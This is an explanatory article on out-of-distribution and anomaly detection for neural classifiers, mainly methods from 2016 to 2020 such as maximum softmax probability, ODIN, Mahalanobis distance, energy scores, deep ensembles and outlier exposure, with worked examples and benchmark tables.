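# What became of pre-2020 out-of-distribution and anomaly detection research in the age of large pretrained models

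## What out-of-distribution detection was meant to do

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of scoring each input to a machine learning system by how much it differs from the system's training data, so that the system can flag or refuse unusual inputs. An input is in-distribution if it comes from the same source as the training data, or as some other chosen reference set, and out-of-distribution otherwise. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) traces the subject back to 1969, by which time statisticians were defining outliers. The version for deep neural networks took shape around 2016 and 2017, mostly in work on image classifiers, and by 2023 researchers had written hundreds of papers on it.

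*Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives the everyday example of a food classifier that receives a user's selfie. The classifier should reject the photo, but without a detector it labels the face as a dish.

### Why a classifier always names something it knows

An image classifier is a neural network that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list. Engineers train it on many labelled pictures, adjusting its weights until its labels match the ones provided. CIFAR-10, a dataset used in much of this research, has 50,000 training photographs, each 32 pixels square, in ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck.

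Each layer of the network computes a vector of numbers from the picture, its activations. The activations of the last layer but one, often called features or an embedding, feed a final layer that computes one number per class. These numbers are the logits. A function called softmax then converts the logits z₁ to zₖ into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₖ))

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a classifier trained only on cats and dogs. If a photograph gets a logit of 4 for cat and 1 for dog, softmax converts these to probabilities of 95% and 5%. The two probabilities must add up to 100%, which leaves no probability for "neither" when the classifier is shown an aeroplane. Even if the aeroplane produces low logits for both classes, such as −2 and −5, softmax returns 95% and 5% again,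 because its output depends only on the gap between the logits and not on their level. A classifier's confidence usually means its highest probability, which here is the same for the aeroplane as for the cat.

Real networks do behave this way. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and got an average confidence of 91%. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) evolved images by repeatedly mutating them and keeping those that a network labelled most confidently. In fewer than 50 generations, this produced patterns that resembled no digit but that a digit classifier labelled as digits with at least 99.99% confidence. A larger network, trained on ImageNet's 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes, was harder to fool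 with static, but 20,000 generations still produced images for 45 classes that it labelled with at least 99% confidence. These images came from a deliberate search, so they are poor evidence of how often a stray input causes trouble, and the random-noise result is more worrying for ordinary use.

Nguyen and colleagues tried to fix this by adding a "none of the above" class to the digit network and retraining it with the fooling images in that class. They could still evolve new images that fooled the network, even after many rounds of retraining. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, argued more generally that retraining on every kind of picture that does not belong is infeasible, because there is no end to them. They instead left the classifier unchanged and computed a separate score from it.

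### Why safety researchers cared

A system that is unsure of its answer can hand the case to a person, but when it is confident and wrong, nobody has a reason to step in. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) listed this failure as one of five research problems about accidents, which it defined as unintended harm from poorly designed AI systems. Its running example is a fictional cleaning robot. If the robot was trained on factory floors, it might bring harsh chemicals into an office, and if it has never encountered a pet, it might try to wash one with soap. The paper also describes a diagnostic model that may be so sure of a wrong diagnosis that the case never reaches a doctor, and a control agent that may overload a power grid because it misjudges that a region is short of electricity. It warns that safety checks can fail in the same way when they are themselves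 trained models. For example, if a robot relies on learned vision to confirm that its route is clear, the check can fail silently on a scene unlike its training data.

In the formal set-up of Amodei and colleagues, a model trains on one distribution, p₀, and then runs on another, p*. Its builders have plenty of labelled data from p₀ and little or none from p*. They wanted the model to often perform well on p*, and to detect when it is performing badly so that it can act cautiously or ask for human input. Work on the first goal is called OOD generalisation, or robustness. OOD detection is an attempt at the second.

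Amodei and colleagues also recognised that detection solves only part of the problem. Asking a human for help requires a clear question and time to wait for the answer, and they knew of no work that combined detectors with cautious fallback behaviour. Most of the benchmark papers that followed evaluate the detector's score but not what the system should do with it.

### Kinds of strangeness

Under semantic shift, an input belongs to a class that the model never trained on, as when a vision system meets a bicycle for the first time. Under covariate shift, the class is familiar and only its appearance has changed, as when a system trained on daytime images has to work at night. Both examples come from *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024). Amodei and colleagues use "covariate shift" more strictly, for the assumption that the right answer to any given input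 stays fixed while the distribution of inputs changes, and they warn that this assumption is untestable.

The two shifts usually call for opposite responses. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) points out that a blurry photograph of a dog still shows a dog, and a good classifier should generalise and answer "dog". A cat-and-dog classifier cannot give the right label to an aeroplane, however robust it is, so its best available response is to detect that the image is outside its classes and decline to label it. Yang and colleagues note that in high-risk work such as medical imaging, people may want a model to refuse anything that deviates from its training data, even where the classes are the same. Most of the field nevertheless settled on detecting semantic shift.

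Some semantic shifts are much easier to detect than others. *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan, 2021) illustrates this with classifiers trained on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes of mammals, fish, flowers, household devices and so on. Detecting pictures of house numbers cropped from street photographs is a far-OOD task, because the digits look like nothing in the training set. Detecting photographs from CIFAR-10, a sister dataset, is a near-OOD task, because the two datasets share no classes but have many similar ones, such as trucks in CIFAR-10 and pickup trucks in CIFAR-100. At the time, the best detectors ranked a house number as more unusual than a CIFAR-100 photograph about 99% of the time, compared with about 85% for a CIFAR-10 photograph.

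"Near" and "far" have no sharp definition. ImageNet's thousand classes cover too wide a range to sort outlier datasets by meaning, so Zhang and colleagues grouped the datasets by how badly existing detectors did on them. In their grouping, near-OOD means hard for those detectors. Zhang and colleagues also looked for a formal definition of "out-of-distribution" in earlier papers, including the founding ones, and found none. Their own definition requires, roughly, that some region of possible inputs contain nearly all of the outliers and almost none of the reference data.

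Researchers in neighbouring fields work on much the same problem under other names. Open-set recognition is nearly the same task, but its researchers tend to split one dataset's classes into known and unknown instead of using a second dataset. Anomaly detection treats all the normal data as a single class, and a typical use is finding defective parts on an assembly line. Salehi and colleagues complain that researchers in these fields worked in isolation and presented the same idea as new in each.

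### The standard test

The usual experiment has changed little since Hendrycks and Gimpel set it out. Researchers train a classifier on one dataset, such as CIFAR-10, then mix held-out test images from that dataset with images from another. They compute a score for every image and measure how well the scores separate the two groups. The simplest score is based on the classifier's confidence, with lower confidence giving a higher score. In use, an engineer would pick a threshold and flag every image that scores above it.

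Much of the work goes into keeping the test valid. OpenOOD, a common benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, pairs CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet (shrunken ImageNet photographs) as near-OOD sets, and with handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenes as far-OOD sets. Zhang and colleagues removed 1,203 Tiny ImageNet images and 1,305 scenes whose content overlapped with CIFAR's classes. They also keep separate outliers for tuning, from categories that do not appear in the test. Earlier practice was less strict. Liang and colleagues tuned their method on 1,000 images from each outlier dataset that they then tested on. This assumes that one knows in advance what kinds of outliers will appear, though they reported that the choice of tuning outliers seemed not to matter. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) still uses the same CIFAR groups.

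Two numbers usually summarise the result, and ten invented scores are enough to show how they work. A higher score means a stranger image.

| Images | Scores |
|---|---|
| Five CIFAR-10 photographs (normal) | 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40 |
| Five house numbers (outliers) | 0.15, 0.50, 0.70, 0.80, 0.90 |

AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen outlier scores higher than a randomly chosen normal image. Five outliers and five normal images make 25 pairs. The four outliers at 0.50 and above each score higher than all five normal images, which accounts for 20 pairs. The outlier at 0.15 scores higher than only the normal images at 0.05 and 0.10, which adds two more. The AUROC is therefore 22 out of 25, or 88%. Guessing would give 50%, and a perfect detector would give 100%. AUROC stands for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the share of outliers caught against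 the share of normal images flagged by mistake as the threshold moves from high to low. The area under this curve equals the chance calculated from the pairs.

FPR95, the false positive rate at 95% true positives, measures a detector at a single threshold. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, set the threshold low enough to catch 95% of the outliers and report the share of normal images that it also flags. With only five outliers, 95% means all five, so the threshold has to drop to 0.15. Three of the five normal images score above that, so the FPR95 is 60%. Liang and colleagues instead set the threshold so that 95% of the normal images pass and report the share of outliers that also pass. In the example, that puts the threshold just above 0.40, where one of the five outliers passes and the FPR95 is 20%. The detector and the scores are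 the same in both cases, and the AUROC is 88% either way, but an FPR95 means little until one knows which group counts as positive.

Hendrycks and Gimpel preferred AUROC to plain accuracy because a detector that never flags anything is 99% accurate when one input in a hundred is an outlier. But AUROC and FPR95 both ignore how rare outliers are, so they can make a detector look better than it is. A detector that catches 95% of outliers and flags 5% of normal inputs would do well on most of these benchmarks, but if one input in a thousand is an outlier, it raises about 50 false alarms for each outlier it catches. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich tested with far more outliers, one for every five normal examples. To account for how common outliers are, both papers also report a measure based on precision, the share of flagged inputs that are outliers.

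### What foundation models changed

Out-of-distribution detection was set up for a classifier with a fixed list of classes and an identifiable training set. Foundation models, which developers pretrain on broad data and then adapt to many tasks, fit neither assumption well. CLIP, pretrained on 400 million captioned images from the internet, can sort photographs into whatever classes a user types in, and few ordinary photographs are unlike its training data. Zhang and colleagues had to exempt such models from their rule that a classifier under test learns only from in-distribution images. Language models answer in free text and need no class list. It is also unclear which data should count as their "distribution", since the web text used for pretraining covers nearly everything, while the conversations that developers later use to teach them safe behaviour cover far less.

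Researchers have drawn five conclusions from this change, not all of them compatible. One is that pretraining solved the old benchmarks. Fort and colleagues, for example, raised the AUROC on CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 from 85% to 96% by starting from a pretrained network. Another is that robust models made detection less necessary, because inputs a model answers correctly need flagging less, even if they are unfamiliar. Li and colleagues argue that the methods addressed the wrong question from the start, since doubt about which known class fits an image differs from doubt about whether any of them does. Miyai, Yang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* that pretrained models changed the problem itself, and an outlier is now an image that matches none of the class names a user supplies, whatever the model saw in pretraining.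 Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) argue in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* that the old scores carry over to language models, where they can catch harmful conversations missed by guard models, which are classifiers trained on labelled examples of harm.

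## Scores computed from a trained classifier

The scores that these five views concern mostly date from 2016 to 2020. Most are practical because an engineer can compute them from a working image classifier without retraining it. The maximum softmax probability and ODIN use the classifier's probabilities, the energy score uses its logits, and the Mahalanobis score uses its features. Deep ensembles take more compute because they require training several classifiers.

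### Maximum softmax probability

Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed the simplest score. It is the largest softmax probability that the classifier gives for an input x:

MSP(x) = maxᵢ pᵢ

A low maximum softmax probability (MSP) marks the input as suspect. For example, suppose a three-class classifier outputs the logits (4, 1, 0). Their exponentials are 54.6, 2.7 and 1, which add up to 58.3, so the MSP is 54.6 / 58.3, or about 0.94.

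A classifier can be overconfident and still be useful for detection, because a detector only needs to rank normal inputs above anomalous ones. One digit classifier was 91% confident about random noise, but its maximum softmax probability (MSP) was higher for a real digit than for a noise image 90% of the time.

Hendrycks and Gimpel tested the score on two tasks. In misclassification detection, every input comes from the usual source, and the score has to separate correctly labelled inputs from mislabelled ones. The AUROC (here the chance that a correctly labelled image has a higher MSP than a mislabelled one) was 97% for handwritten digits, 93% for CIFAR-10 and 87% for CIFAR-100. Average confidence in the wrong answers was still 86%, 80% and 66%, so anyone who read the probabilities literally would have trusted most of the mistakes.

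The other task was OOD detection. The AUROC against photographs of scenes was 95% for a CIFAR-10 classifier and 91% for a CIFAR-100 classifier. It was 85% for telling digits from typeset letters. Text gave the weakest results. A classifier trained on 15 newsgroup topics reached 75% against five topics left out of its training, and a grammar tagger trained on *Wall Street Journal* articles reached only 61% against blog posts. The tagger's average confidence on the blog posts was 93%. Hendrycks and Gimpel attributed this to the blog posts being close in style to the newspaper.

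The MSP falls when an input confuses the classifier, but an input can be unusual without doing that, as one of Hendrycks and Gimpel's speech experiments helps to show. They trained a network to recognise speech sounds, then tested it on recordings with background noise from airports, restaurants and trains. Its error rate rose only from 29.7% to 30.4%. Across eight kinds of noise and a set of Chinese recordings, the MSP's average AUROC was 80%. Hendrycks and Gimpel then attached an extra component and trained it to tell clean recordings from ones with artificial noise. This reached 97%, although the test noises differed from those used in training. Li and colleagues later drew a similar distinction when they argued that such scores measure the wrong thing.

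### ODIN

Liang and colleagues developed ODIN (out-of-distribution detector for neural networks), which keeps the softmax probability but makes two changes to how the classifier computes it.

The first is temperature scaling, which divides every logit by a constant T before the softmax:

S(x; T) = maxᵢ exp(zᵢ/T) / (exp(z₁/T) + … + exp(zₖ/T))

At T = 1 this is the MSP. Liang and colleagues usually found T = 1000 best, which makes all the probabilities nearly equal and leaves only tiny differences between inputs. Invented logits for a classifier with the classes dog, cat, car and truck show how this can help. A photograph of a dog might produce (6, 5, 0, 0), because dogs look somewhat like cats and nothing like vehicles, while an unfamiliar object might produce (6, 3, 3, 3). At T = 1 the dog scores 0.73 and the object 0.87, so the unfamiliar input wrongly scores higher. At T = 1000 the dog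 scores 0.2508 and the object 0.2506, which corrects the order. The MSP depends heavily on the closest rival class, whereas at high temperatures the score depends almost entirely on the average gap between the top logit and the others, which is 4.3 for the dog and 3 for the object. Liang and colleagues found the same pattern in their own networks, where the lower logits were more spread out for familiar images than for outliers.

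The second change is to the picture. For every pixel, ODIN computes whether a slight increase would raise or lower the score, then moves the pixel by a small fixed amount ε in the direction that raises it:

x̃ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ log S(x; T))

The network then processes the altered image x̃, and S(x̃; T) is the final score. The alteration raises every image's score, but familiar images tend to have steeper gradients, so their scores rise more, which separates them further from unfamiliar images. The effect reverses if ε is too large, and Liang and colleagues searched only values between 0 and 0.004.

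Liang and colleagues' best-known result comes from a DenseNet, a common image network design, trained on CIFAR-10 and tested against cropped Tiny ImageNet pictures. With the threshold set so that 95% of CIFAR-10 images passed, the share of outliers that also passed fell from 34.7% with the MSP to 4.3% with ODIN. Other cases improved proportionally less. The share fell from 38.9% to 23.4% for a Wide ResNet, another network design, on the same two datasets, and from 82.2% to 44.3% for a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100 and tested against Tiny ImageNet pictures that were shrunk instead of cropped. ODIN barely helped with near-OOD images. When they used CIFAR-10 as the outliers for a CIFAR-100 classifier, 81.8% of them passed under the MSP and 81.4% under ODIN.

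### Mahalanobis distance

A classifier's probabilities only show how well an image fits each known class relative to the others. In *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018) instead used the features f(x), which the classifier computes before the probabilities, and measured how far an input's features lie from those of the training images.

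They compute the average feature vector μ_c of each class c over the training images, and one covariance matrix Σ, shared by all classes, which records how much each feature varies around those averages and which features vary together. The squared Mahalanobis distance from an input to a class is

d²(x, c) = (f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c)

and the score is the distance to the nearest class. Inputs far from every class count as outliers.

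The matrix Σ⁻¹ rescales distance by how much the features usually vary. For example, suppose a class has two independent features with mean (0, 0) and variances of 4 and 0.25. The points (2, 0) and (0, 2) are both at Euclidean distance 2 from the mean, but their squared Mahalanobis distances are 2²/4 = 1 and 2²/0.25 = 16. The second point is farther because a value of 2 is very unusual for a feature with a standard deviation of 0.5, though ordinary for one with a standard deviation of 2.

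The formula assumes that the features of each class form a bell-shaped (Gaussian) cloud, and that all the clouds have the same shape. Lee and colleagues justify this with the known result that, for features distributed this way, the probability of each class given the features has exactly the softmax form. The features of a network with a softmax layer might well form such clouds, but the result doesn't prove that they do. Lee and colleagues also classified test images by the nearest cloud and found that accuracy matched the original classifier's. That is good evidence that familiar images lie near their own class, but it doesn't show where unfamiliar images fall.

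Lee and colleagues also added two refinements. The first changes the input, as ODIN does, but moves the image towards the nearest class. The second takes a weighted sum of the distances computed at several layers of the network. Much of the method's strength came from these additions. The table breaks down Lee and colleagues' results for a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, giving the share of house-number images caught when 95% of CIFAR-10 images pass.

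| Method | Outliers caught |
|---|---|
| MSP | 32.5% |
| Mahalanobis distance, last features only | 54.5% |
| ODIN | 86.6% |
| Mahalanobis distance with input change | 92.3% |
| Mahalanobis distance with several layers | 91.5% |
| Mahalanobis distance with both | 96.4% |

The full method beat ODIN on every dataset pair tested. With a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100 and photographs of scenes as outliers, it caught 90.9% of the outliers, against 45.6% for ODIN. It also detected adversarial images, which are normal images that an attacker has altered slightly to make the classifier err. For one strong attack on CIFAR-10, its AUROC was 95.8%, against 82.2% for the best earlier detector. Zhang and colleagues describe a later variant, the relative Mahalanobis distance, which corrects the score with a background term computed from a single cloud for all classes together.

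### The trouble with tuning on outliers

ODIN needs values for T and ε, and the full Mahalanobis method needs ε and a weight for every layer. The best values are those that best separate normal images from outliers, so they can't be chosen directly from the training data, which contain no outliers. Lee and colleagues therefore tuned on samples of the test outliers, as Liang and colleagues had, and used them to train a small classifier that set the layer weights.

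Lee and colleagues also criticised the practice, since samples of the outliers are often unavailable in advance. A method tuned in this way has an advantage in a benchmark that it would not have in use. They measured how much this mattered by repeating their tests with adversarial versions of the normal images in place of real outliers for tuning. Sometimes the change made little difference. For a CIFAR-10 ResNet facing photographs of scenes, the Mahalanobis method still caught 98.1% of outliers, down from 98.9%. For a CIFAR-100 ResNet facing house numbers, it made a large one:

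| Method | Tuned on house numbers | Tuned on adversarial images |
|---|---|---|
| MSP (nothing to tune) | 20.3% | 20.3% |
| ODIN | 62.7% | 12.2% |
| Mahalanobis | 91.9% | 41.9% |

The percentages are again the share of outliers caught when 95% of normal images pass. Without suitable tuning data, ODIN did worse than plain MSP, which it was meant to improve. Lee and colleagues state that their method tuned without outliers outperforms even ODIN tuned with them. That holds for many of their pairs, but in this one their method caught only 41.9%, compared with 62.7% for ODIN.

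Liang and colleagues had a partial defence, since they had tuned ODIN on one outlier dataset and tested it on others. For the CIFAR-10 DenseNet, 7.5% of the shrunken Tiny ImageNet pictures passed under nearly every choice of tuning set, including random noise. When they tuned on cropped scenes, 14.9% passed, still far below the MSP's 40.7%. But all of these outliers were far from the training classes. Liang and colleagues also trained a network on 80 of CIFAR-100's classes and treated the other 20 as outliers. The best temperature was 1 for those 20 classes and 1000 for each of the five outside photograph sets. Settings tuned on far outliers are therefore a poor guide to the best settings for near ones, and vice versa. Even with the best settings, 81.1% of the images from the 20 classes passed, compared with 84.1% under the MSP.

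Later work, such as *Generalized ODIN* (2020), tried to remove the need for outliers. The method changes the classifier's design so that its confidence is split into a dividend and a divisor during training. Unlike ODIN, it therefore cannot be applied to an already trained network.

### Energy

Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a score with nothing to tune. Like the MSP, it starts from the logits, but it omits the step that turns them into probabilities:

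E(x) = −T · log(exp(z₁/T) + … + exp(zₖ/T))

The energy score is named after free energy in physics, which has a similar formula. High energy indicates an outlier. The largest logit dominates the sum in the formula, so the energy is roughly the negative of that logit. Liu and colleagues found that raising the temperature T made detection worse, unlike in ODIN, so they left it at 1.

For the logits (4, 1, 0), the exponentials add up to 58.3, so the energy is −log 58.3, or about −4.07. Adding 6 to each logit gives (10, 7, 6). The MSP stays at about 0.94 because it depends only on the gaps between the logits, but the energy also depends on their overall level and falls to about −10.07. Liu and colleagues give a real example in which a CIFAR-10 classifier had nearly the same confidence for two images, 1.0 for a CIFAR-10 photograph and 0.99 for a house number, but energies of −11.19 and −7.11.

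A short equation connects the two scores. The logarithm of the MSP equals the energy plus the largest logit:

log MSP(x) = E(x) + maxᵢ zᵢ

In the example, −4.07 + 4 and −10.07 + 10 both give −0.07, whose exponential is about 0.94. Familiar images tend to have lower energies and higher top logits than outliers, so these differences partly cancel when the two terms are added.

Liu and colleagues also argue that training lowers the energy of the training data, so that energy reflects how common an input is in that data. The training loss does not guarantee this, because it depends only on the softmax probabilities. Adding the same amount to every logit changes the energy but not those probabilities, so a network could fit its training data equally well with energies at any level. In practice, familiar images do often get lower energies.

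The experiments had mixed results. Liu and colleagues trained a Wide ResNet and averaged each score's performance over six outlier datasets of textures, house numbers and scenes. FPR95 is the share of outliers accepted as normal when 95% of normal images are, so lower is better.

| Score | CIFAR-10 FPR95 | CIFAR-10 AUROC | CIFAR-100 FPR95 | CIFAR-100 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 51.0% | 90.9% | 80.4% | 75.5% |
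| ODIN | 35.7% | 91.1% | 74.6% | 77.4% |
| Mahalanobis | 37.1% | 93.3% | 54.0% | 84.1% |
| Energy | 33.0% | 91.9% | 73.6% | 79.6% |

On CIFAR-10, energy's FPR95 was 18 points lower than the MSP's, which is the result the abstract reports. Its AUROC was only one point higher, so energy did much better at that threshold but barely better at ranking images overall. On two of the six outlier sets, textures and house numbers, its AUROC was lower than the MSP's. The Mahalanobis score was clearly best on CIFAR-100, but unlike the others, it may need extra data for tuning.

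Energy's advantage over the MSP did not always hold for larger images and more classes. *Unleashing Mask* (2023) compares the scores on an ImageNet classifier, with photographs of wildlife, textures and two sets of scenes as outliers. The average AUROC was 85.2% for the MSP, 84.8% for ODIN and 82.8% for energy. Both the MSP and energy are still used as baselines. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), which evaluates detectors for plant disease classifiers, applies the energy score to a trained network by substituting it for the MSP.

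### Deep ensembles

A single network can be confidently wrong about a strange picture, but there is less reason for several networks to be wrong in the same way. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, built a method on this idea. They train M networks of the same design on the full training set, each from different random starting weights and with the examples in a different order. They recommend M = 5. For a new input, they average the networks' probabilities:

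p(class | x) = (1/M) · (p₁(class | x) + … + p_M(class | x))

The uncertainty score is the entropy of the averaged probabilities, −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ. Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes are equally probable.

Suppose five cat-and-dog classifiers receive a photograph of an aeroplane, and their probabilities for "cat" are 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.20 and 0.10. Each network is at least 80% confident in its answer, but the average is close to even, at 0.60 for cat and 0.40 for dog. On a photograph of a cat, all five would agree, and the averaged confidence would stay high.

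The main alternative at the time was the Bayesian neural network, which learns a range of plausible values for each weight instead of a single value. Exact versions take too much computation, so researchers used approximations. A popular one, Monte Carlo dropout, runs a single network many times with a random selection of its units switched off and averages the outputs. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues compared it with ensembles by training on some classes and testing on others. In one test, they trained networks on handwritten digits and tested them on letters from A to J. In another, they trained on house numbers and tested on CIFAR-10 photographs. On the unknown classes, entropy rose much faster for ensembles as they grew, while dropout still gave almost certain predictions for some letters. A third test, on ImageNet with dogs as the known classes and everything else as unknown, had no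 dropout comparison, but uncertainty on the unknown classes improved as the ensemble grew. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues presented these results mostly as histograms of entropy, without AUROC or FPR95, so they are hard to compare with the scores above.

Ensembles also classify more accurately. On ImageNet, the error rate fell from 22.2% with one network to 19.1% with five and 18.7% with ten. But the method only catches inputs on which the networks disagree. In the test with letters, agreement was highest on the letter I, which looks like the digit 1. An ensemble of five takes about five times the computing and storage of a single network, in training and in use.

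### Whether confidence stays honest as data change

All of these papers test whether a detector can tell one dataset from another. In use, data often drift gradually, and the inputs still belong to known classes. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) tested whether confidence falls in step with accuracy during such drift. It left out methods such as ODIN and Mahalanobis, partly because methods that rely on a known set of outliers are hard to compare fairly with ones that do not. It compared the plain softmax probability with ensembles of ten models, Monte Carlo dropout, several Bayesian approximations, and temperature scaling in its more common use. That use is to choose a single T on held-out normal data so that the probabilities match how often the classifier is right.

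Their main measure for known classes was calibration. When a well-calibrated classifier labels images with 80% confidence, about 80% of those labels are correct. The expected calibration error groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups, weighted by group size.

For images, they applied 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, to the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test sets, each at five levels of severity. The table gives the calibration error in percentage points. For each dataset, the first figure is the median over the distorted versions and the second is the 75th percentile.

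| Method | CIFAR-10 median | CIFAR-10 upper quartile | ImageNet median | ImageNet upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 12.7 | 28.8 | 10.2 | 16.4 |
| Temperature scaling | 4.9 | 18.0 | 7.2 | 12.9 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 3.4 | 17.4 | 4.3 | 10.9 |
| Ensemble of ten | 3.7 | 11.0 | 3.2 | 5.3 |

Every method became less reliable as the distortion grew. Temperature scaling worked well on normal and mildly distorted images but got worse with heavier distortion, because T suits the data on which the engineer chose it. Ovadia and colleagues also imitated drift in a dataset of 37 million online advertisements by randomly replacing categories. On that dataset, temperature scaling did worse than no correction on the Brier score, which combines calibration and accuracy. Ensembles did best overall, and most of their benefit came from the first five networks. To check whether the extra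 weights explained this advantage, Ovadia and colleagues trained single networks with twice as many filters, and these were no better calibrated under medium or heavy distortion.

The ranking was different on handwritten digits, where one of the Bayesian approximations beat every other method under heavy shift. Ovadia and colleagues could not get it to work well on ImageNet or text. Digits were among the most common test datasets of the period, but a win on them was weak evidence about larger problems.

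They also ran a more realistic test of unknown classes. They trained a classifier to recognise ten kinds of bacteria from stretches of DNA, then gave it DNA from those ten and from 60 others. Ensembles again did best, but even among the sequences that the ensemble labelled with at least 90% confidence, fewer than 65% of the labels were correct.

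## Training on outliers and modelling the data itself

Besides computing scores from a trained classifier, researchers tried two approaches that need extra training. One includes some outliers in the classifier's training. The other trains a separate model on the inputs without their labels, to estimate how probable a new input is.

### Outlier exposure

Unlike Nguyen and colleagues, who had retrained a network on fooling images, Hendrycks and colleagues aimed at ordinary stray inputs. They bet that a classifier trained to be unsure about one large, varied collection of outliers would also be unsure about other kinds. Their method, outlier exposure, adds a term to the classifier's training loss:

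loss = average over normal (x, y) of [−log p_y(x)] + λ · average over outliers x′ of [H(U; p(x′))]

The first term is ordinary classification training, which is small when the classifier gives high probability to the correct label y. The second term applies to the outliers, which need no labels. U is the uniform distribution, which gives each of the k classes a probability of 1/k, and H is the cross-entropy:

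H(U; p) = −(1/k) · (log p₁ + … + log pₖ)

This term is smallest when the classifier gives every class equal probability. Its weight λ was 0.5 for images and 1 for text.

If a cat-and-dog classifier gives an aeroplane probabilities of 95% and 5%, its cross-entropy against a uniform target is about 1.52. An even split would give the minimum, 0.69. Training therefore pushes the two logits together for such images, and the MSP falls from 0.95 towards 0.5. Softmax still has no probability for "neither", but an even split now serves the same purpose.

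Classifiers of house numbers, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 were trained with outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of small web pictures. For classifiers of Tiny ImageNet and of Places365, a set of scene photographs, the outliers were pictures from about 22,000 ImageNet classes, excluding the thousand normally used. Text classifiers used sentences from Wikipedia as outliers. Hendrycks and colleagues usually started from a finished classifier and trained it for a few more passes with the new loss. They set λ using artificial outliers such as noise and scrambled pictures. Unlike Liang and colleagues and Lee and colleagues, they never tuned on the outliers used for testing.

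In the table, false alarms are the share of normal inputs flagged when the threshold catches 95% of outliers (90% for text). Each figure uses the MSP as the score and is averaged over several outlier datasets.

| Normal data | AUROC before | AUROC after | False alarms before | False alarms after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 98.0% | 100.0% | 6.3% | 0.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 89.3% | 97.8% | 34.9% | 9.5% |
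| CIFAR-100 | 73.1% | 87.9% | 62.7% | 38.5% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 64.9% | 92.2% | 66.3% | 14.0% |
| Places365 | 66.5% | 90.6% | 63.5% | 28.2% |
| Newsgroup posts | 82.7% | 97.7% | 42.4% | 4.9% |
| Questions by type | 82.1% | 99.3% | 43.5% | 0.8% |
| Film reviews | 61.6% | 89.3% | 74.9% | 27.3% |

The CIFAR-10 classifier's error rate rose only slightly, from 5.16% to 5.27%, and a network trained with outliers from the start had an error rate of 4.26%. The benefit also carried over to outliers that looked little like those used in training. A house-number classifier trained with web photographs as outliers got better at rejecting emojis and letters from street signs.

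The averages make the method look slightly better than it is, because three of the eight outlier sets for each CIFAR classifier were noise or computer-drawn blobs. Results on near-OOD images were mixed. AUROC rose from 87.9% to 93.3% for a CIFAR-10 classifier tested against CIFAR-100 photographs, but only from 75.4% to 75.7% for a CIFAR-100 classifier tested against CIFAR-10 photographs, and from 61.5% to 63.1% for a scene classifier tested against 69 new kinds of scene.

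### What makes a good set of outliers

Hendrycks and colleagues first tried normal images with added noise as the training outliers, but the classifier memorised the noise pattern and detected other outliers no better than before. They also compared their method with an earlier one that trains a generator network to invent outliers near the edge of the normal classes. On CIFAR-10, the false-alarm rate was 32.3% with the plain MSP, 37.3% with invented outliers and 11.8% after exposure to real ones.

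The variety of outliers mattered more than their number. A CIFAR-10 classifier exposed to ten of CIFAR-100's classes averaged 78.5% on a precision-based measure. Thirty classes raised this to 85.1%, and further classes added almost nothing. A sample of 50,000 web images worked nearly as well as a much larger one.

The outliers also had to be hard enough. If raw Wikipedia text differs from the normal text in some trivial way, such as formatting, a classifier can reach a low loss by learning only that difference. Filtering the text to make it more like the normal data improved detection a lot, but giving extra weight to the hardest outliers made the classifier slightly worse at catching plain noise.

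### A class for "none of these"

A more obvious way to use outliers is to add one more class to the classifier and label every outlier with it. Hendrycks and colleagues tried this and found it less effective than training for an even split. Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, compared the two methods using the same artificial outliers, made by randomly changing normal inputs. They trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothing, and tested on handwritten digits. AUROC was 73% with neither method, 88% with the extra class and 90% with the even split. The difference between the last two is too small to be meaningful, given how much the results varied between runs. On DNA sequences the figures were 63%, 65% and 67%, again a small lead for the even split.

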